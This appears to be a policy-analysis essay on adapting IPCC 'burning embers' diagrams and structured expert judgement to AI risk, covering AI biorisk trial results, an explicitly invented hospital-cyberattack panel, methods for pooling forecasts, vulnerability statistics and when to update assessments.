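Suppose that before the laboratory trial an expert gave equal weight to three possibilities: AI makes no difference to a novice's chance of finishing the core tasks, doubles it, or quadruples it. In the trial, 4 of 77 novices succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 succeeded without it. This result fits "no difference" about 2.6 times as well as doubling and about 18 times as well as quadrupling. (Each comparison uses whichever underlying success rate fits that possibility best.) The expert's weights should therefore move to about 69%, 27% and 4%, which nearly rules out quadrupling but leaves doubling a serious possibility. The average multiplier falls from 2.3 to 1.4.

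The expert shouldn't cut the forecast of an epidemic by the same proportion, since novices using AI are only one possible cause. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, tested how real forecasters would react. In this follow-up for the Forecasting Research Institute, 77 people predicted the trial's main result before they knew it:

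| Median prediction of success | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, perhaps because people who have done a task for years forget how hard it is to start. But the virologists may have been closer than the superforecasters on the effect of AI itself. Dividing each group's median forecast with AI by its median without AI suggests that the virologists expected AI to raise success only 1.3-fold, while the superforecasters expected a doubling. The groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between them are noisy.

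The same people estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of them learned the trial's result and answered again: 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2% and the range narrowed a lot. Some of the narrowing may reflect conformity, since they had also seen each other's forecasts.

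Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial with newer models found more successes:

| Success with AI in a repeat trial | Median chance of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

These forecasts come close to what an ember needs, which is a judged risk at several points on a measured scale. The figures lie near a straight line, with each extra percentage point of success adding about 0.02 percentage points of risk. Extended to zero successes, the line gives a risk of about 0.2%. Nobody asked the forecasters about that case, but some remaining risk makes sense, because trained scientists could cause an outbreak without AI and the definition includes laboratory accidents. Because of this remaining risk, one disappointing trial should lower the forecast only a little.

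After seeing the result, the forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those figures could easily be too low, because newer models no longer make some of the errors that earlier models made.

### From the laboratory to an epidemic

Even a perfect trial of laboratory skill would not measure most of the steps that lead to an epidemic. Active Site's participants were mostly students paid by the hour, so its trial could not measure how many people want to cause mass death or whether AI would make more of them try. Active Site also gave participants an equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without raising suspicion. They did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project.

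Police or a supplier might detect a real attempt before a virus got out. If one did get out, the number of deaths would depend on how quickly doctors noticed it and on vaccines, treatment and public health measures. Forecasters have to account for all of this in one number, but the trial provides evidence for only one part of it.

These gaps explain why a weak trial result need not settle policy. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, a standard that requires much less evidence than showing that such help exists.

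### What else is true if AI passes

The largest difficulty with conditional forecasts is that a test result is also a clue about the rest of the world. An invented expert shows how much this can matter. She thinks AI progress will be either fast or slow:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| How likely she thinks it is | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that AI passes the virology test by early 2026 | 84% | 4% |
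| Chance of an epidemic in 2028 | 2.1% | 0.1% |

Before any test result, her forecast is 0.1 × 2.1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.3%. If AI passes, the chance that progress is fast rises to 70%, and her forecast becomes 0.7 × 2.1% + 0.3 × 0.1% = 1.5%. These forecasts match the real panel's medians, but she thinks skill at the virology test adds nothing to the danger and is only evidence of how fast AI is progressing. If a company trained its model to forget virology, the score would change, but her estimate of the risk for a given rate of progress would not.

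Nobody knows how many of the real experts reasoned this way, but the question gave them reason to. They had to imagine a result in early 2026 that most of them did not expect until after 2030. A surprise of that size suggests that AI is also advancing faster than expected in other ways and that governments have had less time to prepare. The same score in 2032 would imply neither, so a lower forecast might be justified.

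The Forecasting Research Institute's two summaries word the condition differently. The chart in its post refers to an evaluation "performed" in the first quarter of 2026, while the chart in its memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, refers to results "achieved" in that quarter. A test performed in 2026 could reveal an ability that AI had gained a year earlier, rather than one first achieved in 2026.

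The follow-up survey also suggests that the 1.5% depended on more than the score. AI had met the condition by April 2025, but the survey later that year had a median of 0.3%, even though it used a slightly wider definition of harm. The panels were different, and some members may not have known about o3's result. The result may also have seemed less alarming once AI had passed and the world looked much the same.

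One remedy is to encourage experts to consider what broader abilities a model would have if it could solve the hardest task in question, rather than only the skills for that task. Murray and colleagues do this in their cyberattack studies. It makes the answers more comparable, though experts can still make different assumptions about those abilities, the date and the defences.

Organisers could also ask for two forecasts. The first would be the risk if the expert learned that AI had passed the test. The second would be the risk if AI passed and everything else matched a written note on who can use the model, which safeguards work, how well DNA companies screen their orders, and how long public health agencies have had to prepare. The invented expert would answer 1.5% to the first and, if the note described the world as she expected it before the test, 0.3% to the second. A government that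 wants an early warning needs the first forecast, but an ember should be based on the second so that its colours change with the capability on its scale and not with whatever else the experts imagined.

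## Combining the answers and drawing the diagram

The median forecast of an outbreak in 2028 did not show the 200-fold spread among the middle half of the answers. An ember compresses a panel's answers even further, into one band of colour.

Nobody appears to have published a burning-embers diagram for AI risk. Searches of the web and preprint archives in December 2026 found none, though one could exist under another name or inside a company. The closest published work is the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which asked about a five-year period rather than levels of capability. The hospital ember below is therefore invented, including its experts and all their answers.

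The column shows the risk to hospital care from cyberattacks in a country of about 60 million people. Its scale is how long a skilled person would need for the longest hacking tasks that a widely available AI model can complete in at least half of its attempts. Risk is high when at least 100 extra deaths a year are likely. The experts assume that attackers have bypassed the model's safeguards and that hospitals take a month to install security updates.

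Five experts privately estimate where risk passes from moderate to high. They answer 8, 16, 16, 32 and 128 hours. After they see each other's reasons, the expert who answered 128 hours lowers the estimate to 64, and the others keep their answers.

### Several ways to combine five answers

In the table, *x* is an expert's best estimate and *n* is the number of experts. *F(x)* is the probability that the transition lies at or below *x* hours, and *w* is an expert's share of the total weight. For the two methods that use *F*, we assume each expert is 90% sure the true value is within a factor of two of their best estimate.

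| Method | Formula | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | The middle answer, in order of size | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| Geometric mean | (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n) | 24 hours | 21 hours |
| Arithmetic mean | (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n | 40 hours | 27 hours |
| Pooled distribution | F(x) = (F₁(x) + … + Fₙ(x)) / n | 20 hours (middle value) | 20 hours |
| Performance weights | F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x) | 56 hours, if the last expert has half the weight | 37 hours |
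| Negotiated consensus | None; the group agrees on a value | Depends on the discussion | Depends on the discussion |

The arithmetic mean does badly here. It puts the transition at 40 hours in round one, although four of the five experts think the risk is already high by then. The last expert's answer accounts for 128 of the 200 hours in the sum.

An arithmetic mean also treats the step from 64 to 128 hours as eight times the step from 8 to 16, while a geometric mean treats both as one doubling. The geometric mean suits a scale on which models advance by doublings, but it assumes that every doubling matters equally, which is doubtful for AI tasks. The median doesn't need that assumption, because the same expert's answer stays in the middle however the organisers space the scale.

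The median would also stay at 16 hours if the last expert had answered 10,000. This protects the result from typing errors and from experts who exaggerate to move it. But an expert with a good reason for disagreeing also has no effect on the median, so the organisers need to publish that reason.

The choice matters because, with task lengths doubling about every 3.6 months, going from 16 to 40 hours takes almost five months. A hospital that waited for the 40-hour mark before buying new defences would spend those months at a risk that most of the panel considered high.

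Climate researchers met the same problem when combining whole embers. Marbaix and colleagues numbered the risk levels from 0 for undetectable to 3 for very high and summarised the embers at each temperature. The median risk reached the moderate level at roughly 1 °C of warming, but the mean only reached it between about 1.2 and 1.4 °C, because a few risks stay low until much higher temperatures. Taking a mean also assumes that a high risk counts twice as much as a moderate one, which nobody has shown.

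### Pools, weights and agreements

Pooling keeps more of the disagreement. In round one, the pooled distribution has a 90% range of about 6 to 170 hours, with a separate hump around 128 hours. In round two, the range is 6 to 86 hours.

Averaging the experts' lower limits and then their upper limits gives too narrow a range, because the result reflects how sure each expert feels but not how much the experts disagree. In round one, geometric means of the limits give a range of 12 to 49 hours, which leaves out the best estimates of two of the five experts.

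Performance weights depend on the test questions that Cooke's method uses to score experts. If the expert who answered 128 hours scores well enough to get half the weight, and the others share the rest equally, the middle of the combined distribution is 56 hours. If that expert scores badly enough to get no weight, the middle is 16 hours. The test questions would have to be very good predictors of judgement about future AI to justify a difference that large. With five experts and questions about past attacks, equal weights are safer.

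A negotiated consensus can take account of reasons that a formula would miss, such as one expert having misread the question. The IPCC's *Chapter 16* describes how a group of authors used this method to set the colours for the five reasons for concern in the 2022 report. Each expert first answered anonymously, and the group then discussed the answers until it agreed. Other chapter authors reviewed the results and changed none of the values.

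The weakness is that readers can't tell whether evidence or a persuasive colleague moved the group. It would help to publish how far the discussion shifted the private answers, measured in doublings:

shift = log₂(agreed value / median of the private answers)

If the hospital panel agreed on 32 hours, the shift would be log₂(32/16), or one doubling, and the organisers would need to explain it to readers. For most panels, the private median is a sensible starting point for the middle of the transition, and the group should move it only for a stated reason.

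### How wide to make the transition

The experts also have to decide where the colour starts and stops changing. As in the IPCC's land report, they usually have to accept less confidence to get a narrower, more useful transition.

The pooled answers from round two make the cost visible:

| Range for the transition | Share of the pooled distribution inside it | Time models would take to cross it at the recent pace |
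|---|---|---|
| 16 to 32 hours | 29% | 3.6 months |
| 8 to 64 hours | 77% | 11 months |
| 6 to 86 hours | 90% | 14 months |

A health minister would prefer the first range because it is almost as specific as a date, but by the panel's own estimates it is more likely to be wrong than right. A panel can also make a range too wide. It could be nearly certain that the transition lies between one minute and 10,000 hours, but nobody could plan around that range.

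The IPCC's confidence levels depend on the quality of the evidence as well as on agreement, so these percentages are not confidence levels. Five experts who have all read the same two incident reports may agree closely, yet their estimate may still deserve low confidence. For the hospital ember, the range from 8 to 64 hours probably merits "medium" confidence at most, and "low" would suit the range from 16 to 32 hours.

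The panel could publish both. Marbaix and colleagues point out that the IPCC's latest assessment of total worldwide damage gave two ranges for the same transition, with more confidence in the wider one. They also found that experts had high or very high confidence in only about 40% of the transitions in recent embers. About 15% had low confidence, and most of those were transitions to very high risk, where studies are scarcer. An AI panel should expect the same pattern, since nobody has observed the most capable systems or the worst attacks.

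The panel should give a separate reason for each end of a range, because an end point without one is probably just a round number. In the column for unique and threatened systems, the IPCC started the transition to moderate risk at 0.4 °C because researchers first detected damage to coral reefs in the 1980s, when the world had warmed by about that much. It ended the transition at 0.7 °C because of later evidence from mountaintops, sea ice and other ecosystems. For hospitals, the reason for 8 hours might be that a model at that level can get from a stolen password to the patient records of a hospital that patches slowly. The reason for 64 hours might be that even the most sceptical expert expects such a model to disable the backups as well.

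### Drawing the column

Suppose the panel settles on a transition from 8 to 64 hours, with a median of 16 hours and medium confidence. That is enough to draw it with *EmberMaker*, a free software library on PyPI for making diagrams in the IPCC's style. The library takes a minimum, median, maximum and confidence level for each transition. Marbaix and colleagues explain that the colour change is halfway complete at the median.

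Each step on the hospital scale is a doubling, so the panel would enter 8, 16 and 64 hours as 3, 4 and 6, the number of doublings from one hour, and label the axis in hours. The column would be yellow up to 8 hours, orange at 16 and fully red from 64. If the colour changes evenly between these points, it would be three quarters of the way from yellow to red at 32 hours. The panel could print dots beside each transition to indicate confidence, as the IPCC does. The transitions to moderate and very high risk would need their own numbers.

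A dated horizontal line should mark what models can do now. In December 2026, the strongest public models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, so the line would be at roughly 40 hours if they are as capable at hacking as at other work. It would cross the column about five sixths of the way from yellow to red. The experts are invented, so this result is not evidence about real hospitals. If the panel had used the arithmetic mean from round one as the midpoint, the line would have crossed at plain orange.

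The caption has to carry whatever the colours can't. The IPCC's caption for its five columns defines each category, states the adaptation assumed, and makes clear that the levels are the judgements of its authors. A caption for the hospital ember might read:

"The diagram shows the risk of extra deaths from AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals that install security updates within a month, assuming attackers have got round the model's safeguards. High risk means that at least 100 extra deaths a year are likely. The midpoint is the median of five experts' answers, which ranged from 8 to 64 hours after two rounds. The risk excludes deaths caused by the defences themselves, such as those from delays while staff update equipment."

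The last sentence follows the IPCC, which keeps harm from people's responses to climate change out of its five columns.

### A second column for well-defended hospitals

A single column for the average hospital would hide much of what a minister needs to know. A 2018 IPCC report rated the risk of illness and death from heat as between moderate and high for warming of 1.5 to 2.5 °C, without considering any planned adaptation. When the 2022 report considered three levels of adaptation, the risk over the same temperatures ranged from moderate to very high, according to Marbaix and colleagues, so the single column had hidden both a better outcome and a worse one.

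The hospital panel could therefore answer again for hospitals that install updates within two days, watch their networks around the clock and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. Suppose the five answers are now 32, 64, 128, 128 and 512 hours. The median is 128 hours, eight times the median in the first column. The transition would run from 32 to 512 hours, and a model at 40 hours would be at a point where the column has only just started to turn orange.

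Eight times is three doublings, so in this example good defences delay the same level of risk by about 11 months at the recent pace. That delay is worth having, but the minister would need to know that the benefit is temporary unless the defences keep improving.

The same experts should judge both columns, using the same definition of "high". Otherwise the difference might come from the panel and not from the defences. In the climate database, for example, high adaptation appears to delay the start of the typical transition to high risk by 0.5 °C and its end by 1 °C. But Marbaix and colleagues had 73 embers for human systems without high adaptation and only 19 with it, so part of the apparent delay may reflect which risks the authors chose to assess.

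If the experts feel unable to judge anything beyond 1,000 hours, the column should stop there. Extending the last colour upwards would suggest that they had considered higher levels and found no further change. Zommers and colleagues used grey above the highest temperature that each report had assessed.

### Showing a divided panel

The first panel had one dissenter, but a panel that splits into two camps needs different treatment. Suppose the five answers were 8, 8, 16, 256 and 256 hours. The geometric mean is 37 hours, a value that none of the experts believes. The median is 16, but it would jump to 256 if the middle expert switched camps. A single column with a transition from 8 to 256 hours would suggest that all five experts are unsure, when both camps are fairly sure of their answers.

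Averages of probabilities can hide disagreement in the same way. If experts give a catastrophe an average chance of 20%, they may all have answered 20%, or one in five may have answered 100% and the rest 0%.

The diagram depends on why the experts disagree. If some are picturing hospitals with staff who watch the network and others are picturing hospitals without them, the panel needs to draw two columns, one for each case, and the disagreement may disappear. If the experts mean different things by "high", they should agree on a definition and answer again.

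If the experts agree on all that and still read the evidence differently, the diagram should show both views. The organisers could split the column lengthwise, write "three experts" under one half and "two experts" under the other, and add a sentence giving each group's main reason. Readers should not assume the majority is right, since replacing one expert could have reversed the split.

Panels can show smaller disagreements by printing a dot for each expert's answer beside the column, which takes up little room. Larger panels could print a curve, as Zommers and colleagues did for the land report's ember on the stability of food supplies. They placed the curves from both private rounds next to the final column. The curves show a lasting disagreement over one transition, which isn't visible in the finished ember.

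### Signs of a badly made diagram

An ember is easy to draw and looks authoritative, so readers should check for these faults before relying on one:

- The levels have no definitions, so the colours record the experts' vocabulary as much as their view of AI.
- The caption mentions only "the experts' average". For the first round of the hospital panel, that could be 16, 24 or 40 hours.
- The colours imply more precision than the answers have. If testers have no tasks between 16 and 64 hours, a smooth blend over that stretch suggests measurements that nobody can make. Separate blocks of colour, or hatching, would be more honest.
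- The caption leaves out safeguards and access. "Widely available" might mean any model on public sale or only models that people can download. Downloadable models trail by four to seven months in hacking, which would put their line at roughly 10 to 19 hours instead of 40. The first column is mostly red at 40 hours but still between yellow and orange at 10.
- The scale stops below the capability of current models. In May 2026, METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. An ember that ended there would have cut off the upper half of the transition, and today's best models would be off the chart.
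- A long stretch of one colour passes for stability. Marbaix and colleagues note that embers can't show risk growing within a level. On the hospital ember, 100 expected deaths a year and 5,000 could both be plain red, as long as hospitals could still recover within a year.

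## Checking the judgements and keeping them current

A hospital that buys new defences because of an ember will want to know whether the experts were right. People usually check a risk estimate against what happened afterwards, as insurers can when they compare a flood-damage model with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that this isn't possible for AI catastrophes, because they haven't happened and good records of near misses are scarce. Waiting for a catastrophe to test the estimates would also defeat the purpose of making them.

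The world has already warmed by about 1.1 °C, so IPCC authors can check the lower part of each column against observed damage. An AI diagram also has a line for today's models, but the harm below it is harder to observe and to trace to AI. Even long observation helps little with rare disasters. Suppose one panel puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 1 in 50 and another puts it at 1 in 500. Ten years without such a pandemic would be only 1.2 times as likely if the second panel was right as if the first was.

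### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

Test questions with known answers, as in Cooke's method, check what panel members know about today's attacks, but not how well they can judge systems that nobody has built yet. Questions about the next few months, such as how many hospitals will report ransomware by the end of March, test that judgement slightly better because panel members can't look up the answers.

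A second panel can show how much the result depends on the choice of experts. It should get the same evidence and definitions as the first panel but have no contact with it. If one panel places the transition to high risk at 16 hours and the other at 64, changing the experts has moved it by two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace. Even if the panels agree, both may be wrong, because they will have read the same few incident reports.

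In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) suggest that organisers of large assessments reduce the work by giving each rater only some of the cases and comparing answers where two raters overlap. They also recommend that raters explain their reasons in words and one scorer convert them all into ratings, so that disagreements reflect the raters' judgement rather than different ideas of what a "3" means. In their pilot, raters covered only 13 of 65 government capabilities, each at most twice, which is too few to show how well this works.

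Sensitivity analysis means changing one estimate at a time to see how much the result changes. The invented figures below are for cyberattacks on hospitals. Multiplying the central estimates gives 120 extra deaths a year, just above the high-risk threshold of 100.

| Factor | Central estimate | Plausible range | Extra deaths a year over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 400 | 200 to 800 | 60 to 240 |
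| Added chance of success due to AI | 5% | 4.5% to 5.5% | 108 to 132 |
| Deaths per successful attack | 6 | 1 to 20 | 20 to 400 |

More research on the chance of success would not change the colour, because the total stays above 100 over the whole range. Research on deaths per attack could change it, so the panel should focus on that. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the factors keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. If they do, the model is internally consistent. But it could still omit the most important factor, and varying the listed factors would not reveal the omission.

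Comparing several models is a better way to find missing factors. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe expected the field to need many models, built on different assumptions. Weather forecasters combine models and give more weight to those that predict better, because they can soon check each forecast against the actual weather. Models of AI catastrophe have no record of tested predictions, so any weights given to them would be another judgement.

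Models that disagree about the total can still help rank safeguards. Suppose one model estimates that offline backups would save 60 lives a year, faster patching 40 and staff training 10, while another estimates 600, 300 and 50. The estimates for backups differ tenfold, too much to determine the colour of the column, but both models rank backups first. A hospital could buy the backups without waiting for the modellers to agree. The case for doing so is weaker if the modellers copied the same assumption about how attackers get in.

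A trial can test a single step of a risk model. In one kind described by Jackson and colleagues, novice hackers get unrestricted access to an AI model and try to complete a challenge. The organisers should write down what the risk model predicts for that step before they see the result, and only then use the result to update the risk model. Otherwise they lose the chance to find out whether the experts were wrong, as the virologists were about novices in the laboratory. A trial of break-ins can't check how many criminals will attempt one or how many patients will die.

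### A surge in recorded software flaws

Incident data are the closest equivalent to the observed damage that climate panels use, but they rarely show whether AI played a part. Jackson and colleagues add that attacks carried out without AI, which are needed for comparison, are becoming harder to find because criminals increasingly use AI in their routine work.

The 2026 figures for security flaws show what a panel can learn from such data. People who find a flaw can have it listed in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The security company Trend Micro gives totals of about 40,000 flaws for 2024 and 48,185 for 2025, and a projection of about 66,000 for 2026. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the 2026 count had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and *Antallet sårbarheter har eksplodert* (Jørgenrud, 2026) describes the total as more than double that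 of 2025.

APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes part of the growth to AI-assisted searching, but also to organisations clearing their backlogs and people examining open-source projects they had largely ignored before. The growth therefore doesn't mean that software became twice as bad. Finding and fixing a flaw can make hospitals safer, even though it adds one to the count.

The number that attackers use has grown much more slowly, at least on one list. Garrity, in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that the security company VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, which was 1.4% of the number newly recorded in the same months. The other figures in this table follow from the growth rates in the same analysis:

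| | Newly recorded flaws | Newly exploited flaws | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | About 24,400 | About 450 | 1.8% |
| First half of 2026 | About 35,400 | 495 | 1.4% |

A low, steady percentage of exploited flaws does not guarantee safety, because the number exploited can rise with the number recorded. If the share were 1.4% every year, attackers would have used about 675 of the flaws recorded in 2025, and would use 1,400 in a year with 100,000 recorded flaws. The danger from exploited flaws could double while the share stayed the same. The share has fallen from 2.7% in late 2023, but the number of exploited flaws has still gone up.

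The ratio also falls automatically when discoveries surge, because new flaws enter the calculation at once but attackers often start using them months or years after publication. Among flaws that attackers use, the median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, which gives hospitals less time to install updates.

Some of the evidence is reassuring. Attackers were using about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, compared with 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. Each flaw was tracked for the same length of time, so the result can't be due to attackers having had less time to exploit the newer ones. Garrity also found signs of exploitation for only 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI's help. He concludes that the effect of AI-assisted discovery has been "real but modest".

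Other lists give a different impression. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports an analysis by Cisco's security researchers in which recorded flaws rose 105% in a year and additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google found exploitation grew by almost 100%. These figures cover different periods and come from different lists. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the 495 flaws on its list against its own decoy machines, and only 12 of those were on the US list. A panel that relied on one list could mistake the way its owner records flaws for a trend in attacks.

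The definition of "exploited" can also change from one figure to another. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports that attackers used 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025, or about 1%. That figure covers only flaws published that year, whereas the 1.4% divides the number of exploited flaws of any age by the number of new ones. Someone comparing the two would see an increase that might not be real.

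None of these figures measures damage. Bettini (2026), announcing another VulnCheck report, says a small subset of flaws causes a disproportionate share of real-world impact. A third of the exploited flaws on VulnCheck's list for early 2026 were in systems for managing websites, but one flaw in the software that runs patient records could do a hospital more harm than all of those together. The 2026 data don't cover deaths, but they are some evidence that attackers don't speed up as fast as discovery does, so the panel could slightly lower its estimate of attempts for the hospital ember.

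### Errors about dates and errors about harm

AI forecasts are easier to score, because many of them concern benchmarks and dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

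| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
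| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effects yet | No large effects yet |

Todd was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters and still missed FrontierMath by 62 percentage points with three months to go. One reason was that progress sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd chose which forecasts to review and scored some of his own, so the sample isn't neutral, but a survey of a much larger group points the same way. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, and OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one.

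Most of these are errors about when a capability would arrive. An ember depends on a judgement about how much harm the capability would do, whatever the year. If the hospital panel had expected models to reach 40 hours in 2029 and they got there in 2026, only the line for today's models would be wrong, and anyone could redraw it in a few minutes. If the panel had misjudged how many patients such a model would endanger, the colours would be in the wrong place, and nobody could detect the error from benchmark scores.

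The two kinds of error aren't completely separate. If the note beside the column gives hospitals a year to prepare but the models arrive after four months, the column no longer describes the actual situation, and the panel needs to judge a case with less preparation.

The last row of the table is the only one about wider effects on society. The forecasters got it right, but they expected much weaker AI. If they had known in 2025 how capable the models of late 2026 would be, many would probably have predicted larger effects on jobs and growth, and they would have been wrong. Their overestimate of the effects at a given level of capability may have cancelled out their underestimate of capability. A panel of the same people might therefore colour an economic column red too low on the scale. I would not apply this conclusion to cyberattacks, because a criminal can adopt a new model much faster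 than a large employer can.

Some of the panel's judgements will become testable as AI advances. The experts make conditional forecasts, which nobody can score until their conditions are met. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. For an ember, the conditions are met one after another as models move up the scale. The panel could record in advance what it expects at each step, using events that hospitals already count, such as closures of more than a day. If it expected 30 closures a year at 40 hours and hospitals report 12, it has a reason to reconsider its judgements for the higher steps. It won't have long to do so, because models may reach the next doubling before the yearly statistics come out.

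### When to update

An IPCC assessment cycle lasts five to seven years, according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024). The world warms by a little over 0.1 °C in six years, so a column is still usable when its replacement arrives. If the length of tasks that AI can finish kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double 20 times in six years, a millionfold increase, and few of the conditions that a panel wrote down at the start would still hold.

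A new model doesn't always require a new ember. If the panel has already judged the level that the model reaches, the organisers only have to move the line to that level. They need to consult the panel again when something changes the relation between capability and harm, or when models approach the top of the assessed scale.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe didn't agree on how often to update, but generally thought that changes in the evidence should prompt updates, and not the calendar alone. A fixed schedule can leave a diagram out of date when AI moves quickly and waste the experts' time when little has changed. Mengesha and colleagues similarly want governments to repeat their planning whenever conditions cross signposts that they agreed in advance. For the hospital ember, the signposts might be:

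- A widely available model comes within one doubling of the highest level that the panel judged.
- Investigators document a kind of attack that the panel hadn't considered.
- A trial or evaluation gives a result outside the range that the panel predicted.
- One of the conditions printed beside the column stops being true.

Agreeing on event triggers in advance makes it harder for a company to argue afterwards that its new model doesn't count. But slow changes, such as hospitals gradually falling behind on updates, may never set off a trigger, so a yearly review is still worth having. Frequent triggers would also overwork a small pool of experts, and workshop participants already worried that risk modelling has too few resources to keep up. Organisers can reduce the work by reopening only the columns that an event affects.

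### A register of assumptions

People can notice that a condition has failed only if the panel wrote it down. Mengesha and colleagues give an example from Britain, where an influenza pandemic was at the top of the government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The preparations didn't anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19. A planner who had recorded "infected people will have symptoms" as an assumption could have looked for evidence against it in the first weeks.

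Jackson and colleagues propose tracking the assumptions behind every estimate, along with the evidence for each and the experts' confidence in it. An invented register for the hospital ember might begin like this:

| Assumption | Evidence and confidence | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals install updates within a month | Survey of 50 hospitals; medium | The typical delay falls below two weeks or exceeds six |
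| Attackers can get round the model's safeguards | Several published methods; high | Testers find no working method for six months |
| Attackers make about 400 attempts a year | Police and insurers' reports; low | Two separate sources report more than 800 |
| A successful attack causes about six deaths | Two studies of past closures; low | A new study puts the figure outside 1 to 20 |

The organisers should assign each row to someone who will see the evidence early. Jackson and colleagues suggest threat reports, incident databases and the logs of requests that attackers send to AI models as sources. AI companies hold those logs, so a register that relies on them needs the companies' cooperation.

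### Keeping successive diagrams comparable

Frequent updates make it harder to tell why a colour moved. The climate columns shifted between reports partly because of new evidence and partly because the definitions and the authors changed, and nobody can now fully separate these causes. An AI panel that updates every few months could accumulate the same confusion much faster.

The simplest precaution is to keep the definitions of the levels fixed. If a government changes the cut-off for "high" from 100 deaths to 50, the organisers should draw the new column under both definitions once, so that readers can see how much of the shift comes from the new cut-off.

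Changes to the capability scale need similar care. METR's revision of its tasks in January 2026, for example, would have moved the line for GPT-5 on the hospital diagram by more than two months' worth of progress, although the model itself had not changed. Testers should run several models on both the old and the new tasks, and the organisers should then redraw the old lines on the new scale.

The organisers can keep each panel's evidence file so that they can later separate the effect of new experts from the effect of new evidence. Suppose the old panel placed the transition at 16 hours. A new panel first reads only the old file and answers 8 hours, then reads all the evidence and answers 4. The first halving comes from the change of experts and the second from the new evidence. The separation won't be perfect, because experts can't forget what they have learned since the old panel met.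 Keeping a few members from one panel to the next would help show how much that knowledge affects the answers.

Written rules help only if people have to follow them. The IPCC has had guidance on describing uncertainty since its 2001 report, when "medium confidence" meant a probability of 33% to 67%. The guidance was updated for the 2007 report to give the three working groups a common language, but it was permissive, and the groups continued to treat uncertainty differently. An AI panel could make its rules binding by refusing to publish a new diagram unless the old one appears beside it and a reason is given for every transition that moved.

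## Using the levels to make decisions

An up-to-date ember shows how risk rises, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept and what to do before it gets worse. Climate negotiators worked through that decision between 2013 and 2015 and left a detailed record.

### From the embers to the Paris goal

In 2010 governments agreed to keep warming below 2 °C and to review later whether that limit was good enough. For the review, their delegates questioned scientists face to face. UNFCCC's *Report on the structured expert dialogue on the 2013–2015 review* (2015) describes the sessions, in which 53 experts, 30 of them from the IPCC, gave 60 presentations and delegates asked some 260 questions.

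The IPCC's experts showed the embers next to two other charts, which connected a judged level of risk to emissions, something governments could control. A delegate could start at a colour, find the temperature, read across to the total carbon dioxide that would cause it, and then find the cut in yearly emissions needed to stay within that total. At 2 °C, three of the five columns were at high risk (threatened systems, extreme weather and the uneven distribution of impacts) and the other two were at moderate risk. Staying within the total for 2 °C required a cut of 40% to 70% by 2050, compared with 2010. AI has no equivalent of the two other charts, because the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling.

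Delegates asked which level of impacts would be safe. The experts replied that the answer involves a value judgement, and that present warming could be unsafe for a village already suffering severe impacts. Participants also objected to the idea that people on small islands could adapt by moving away, because the islanders would lose their livelihoods and culture. The UNFCCC report left decision makers, including local ones, to decide when a risk becomes unacceptable.

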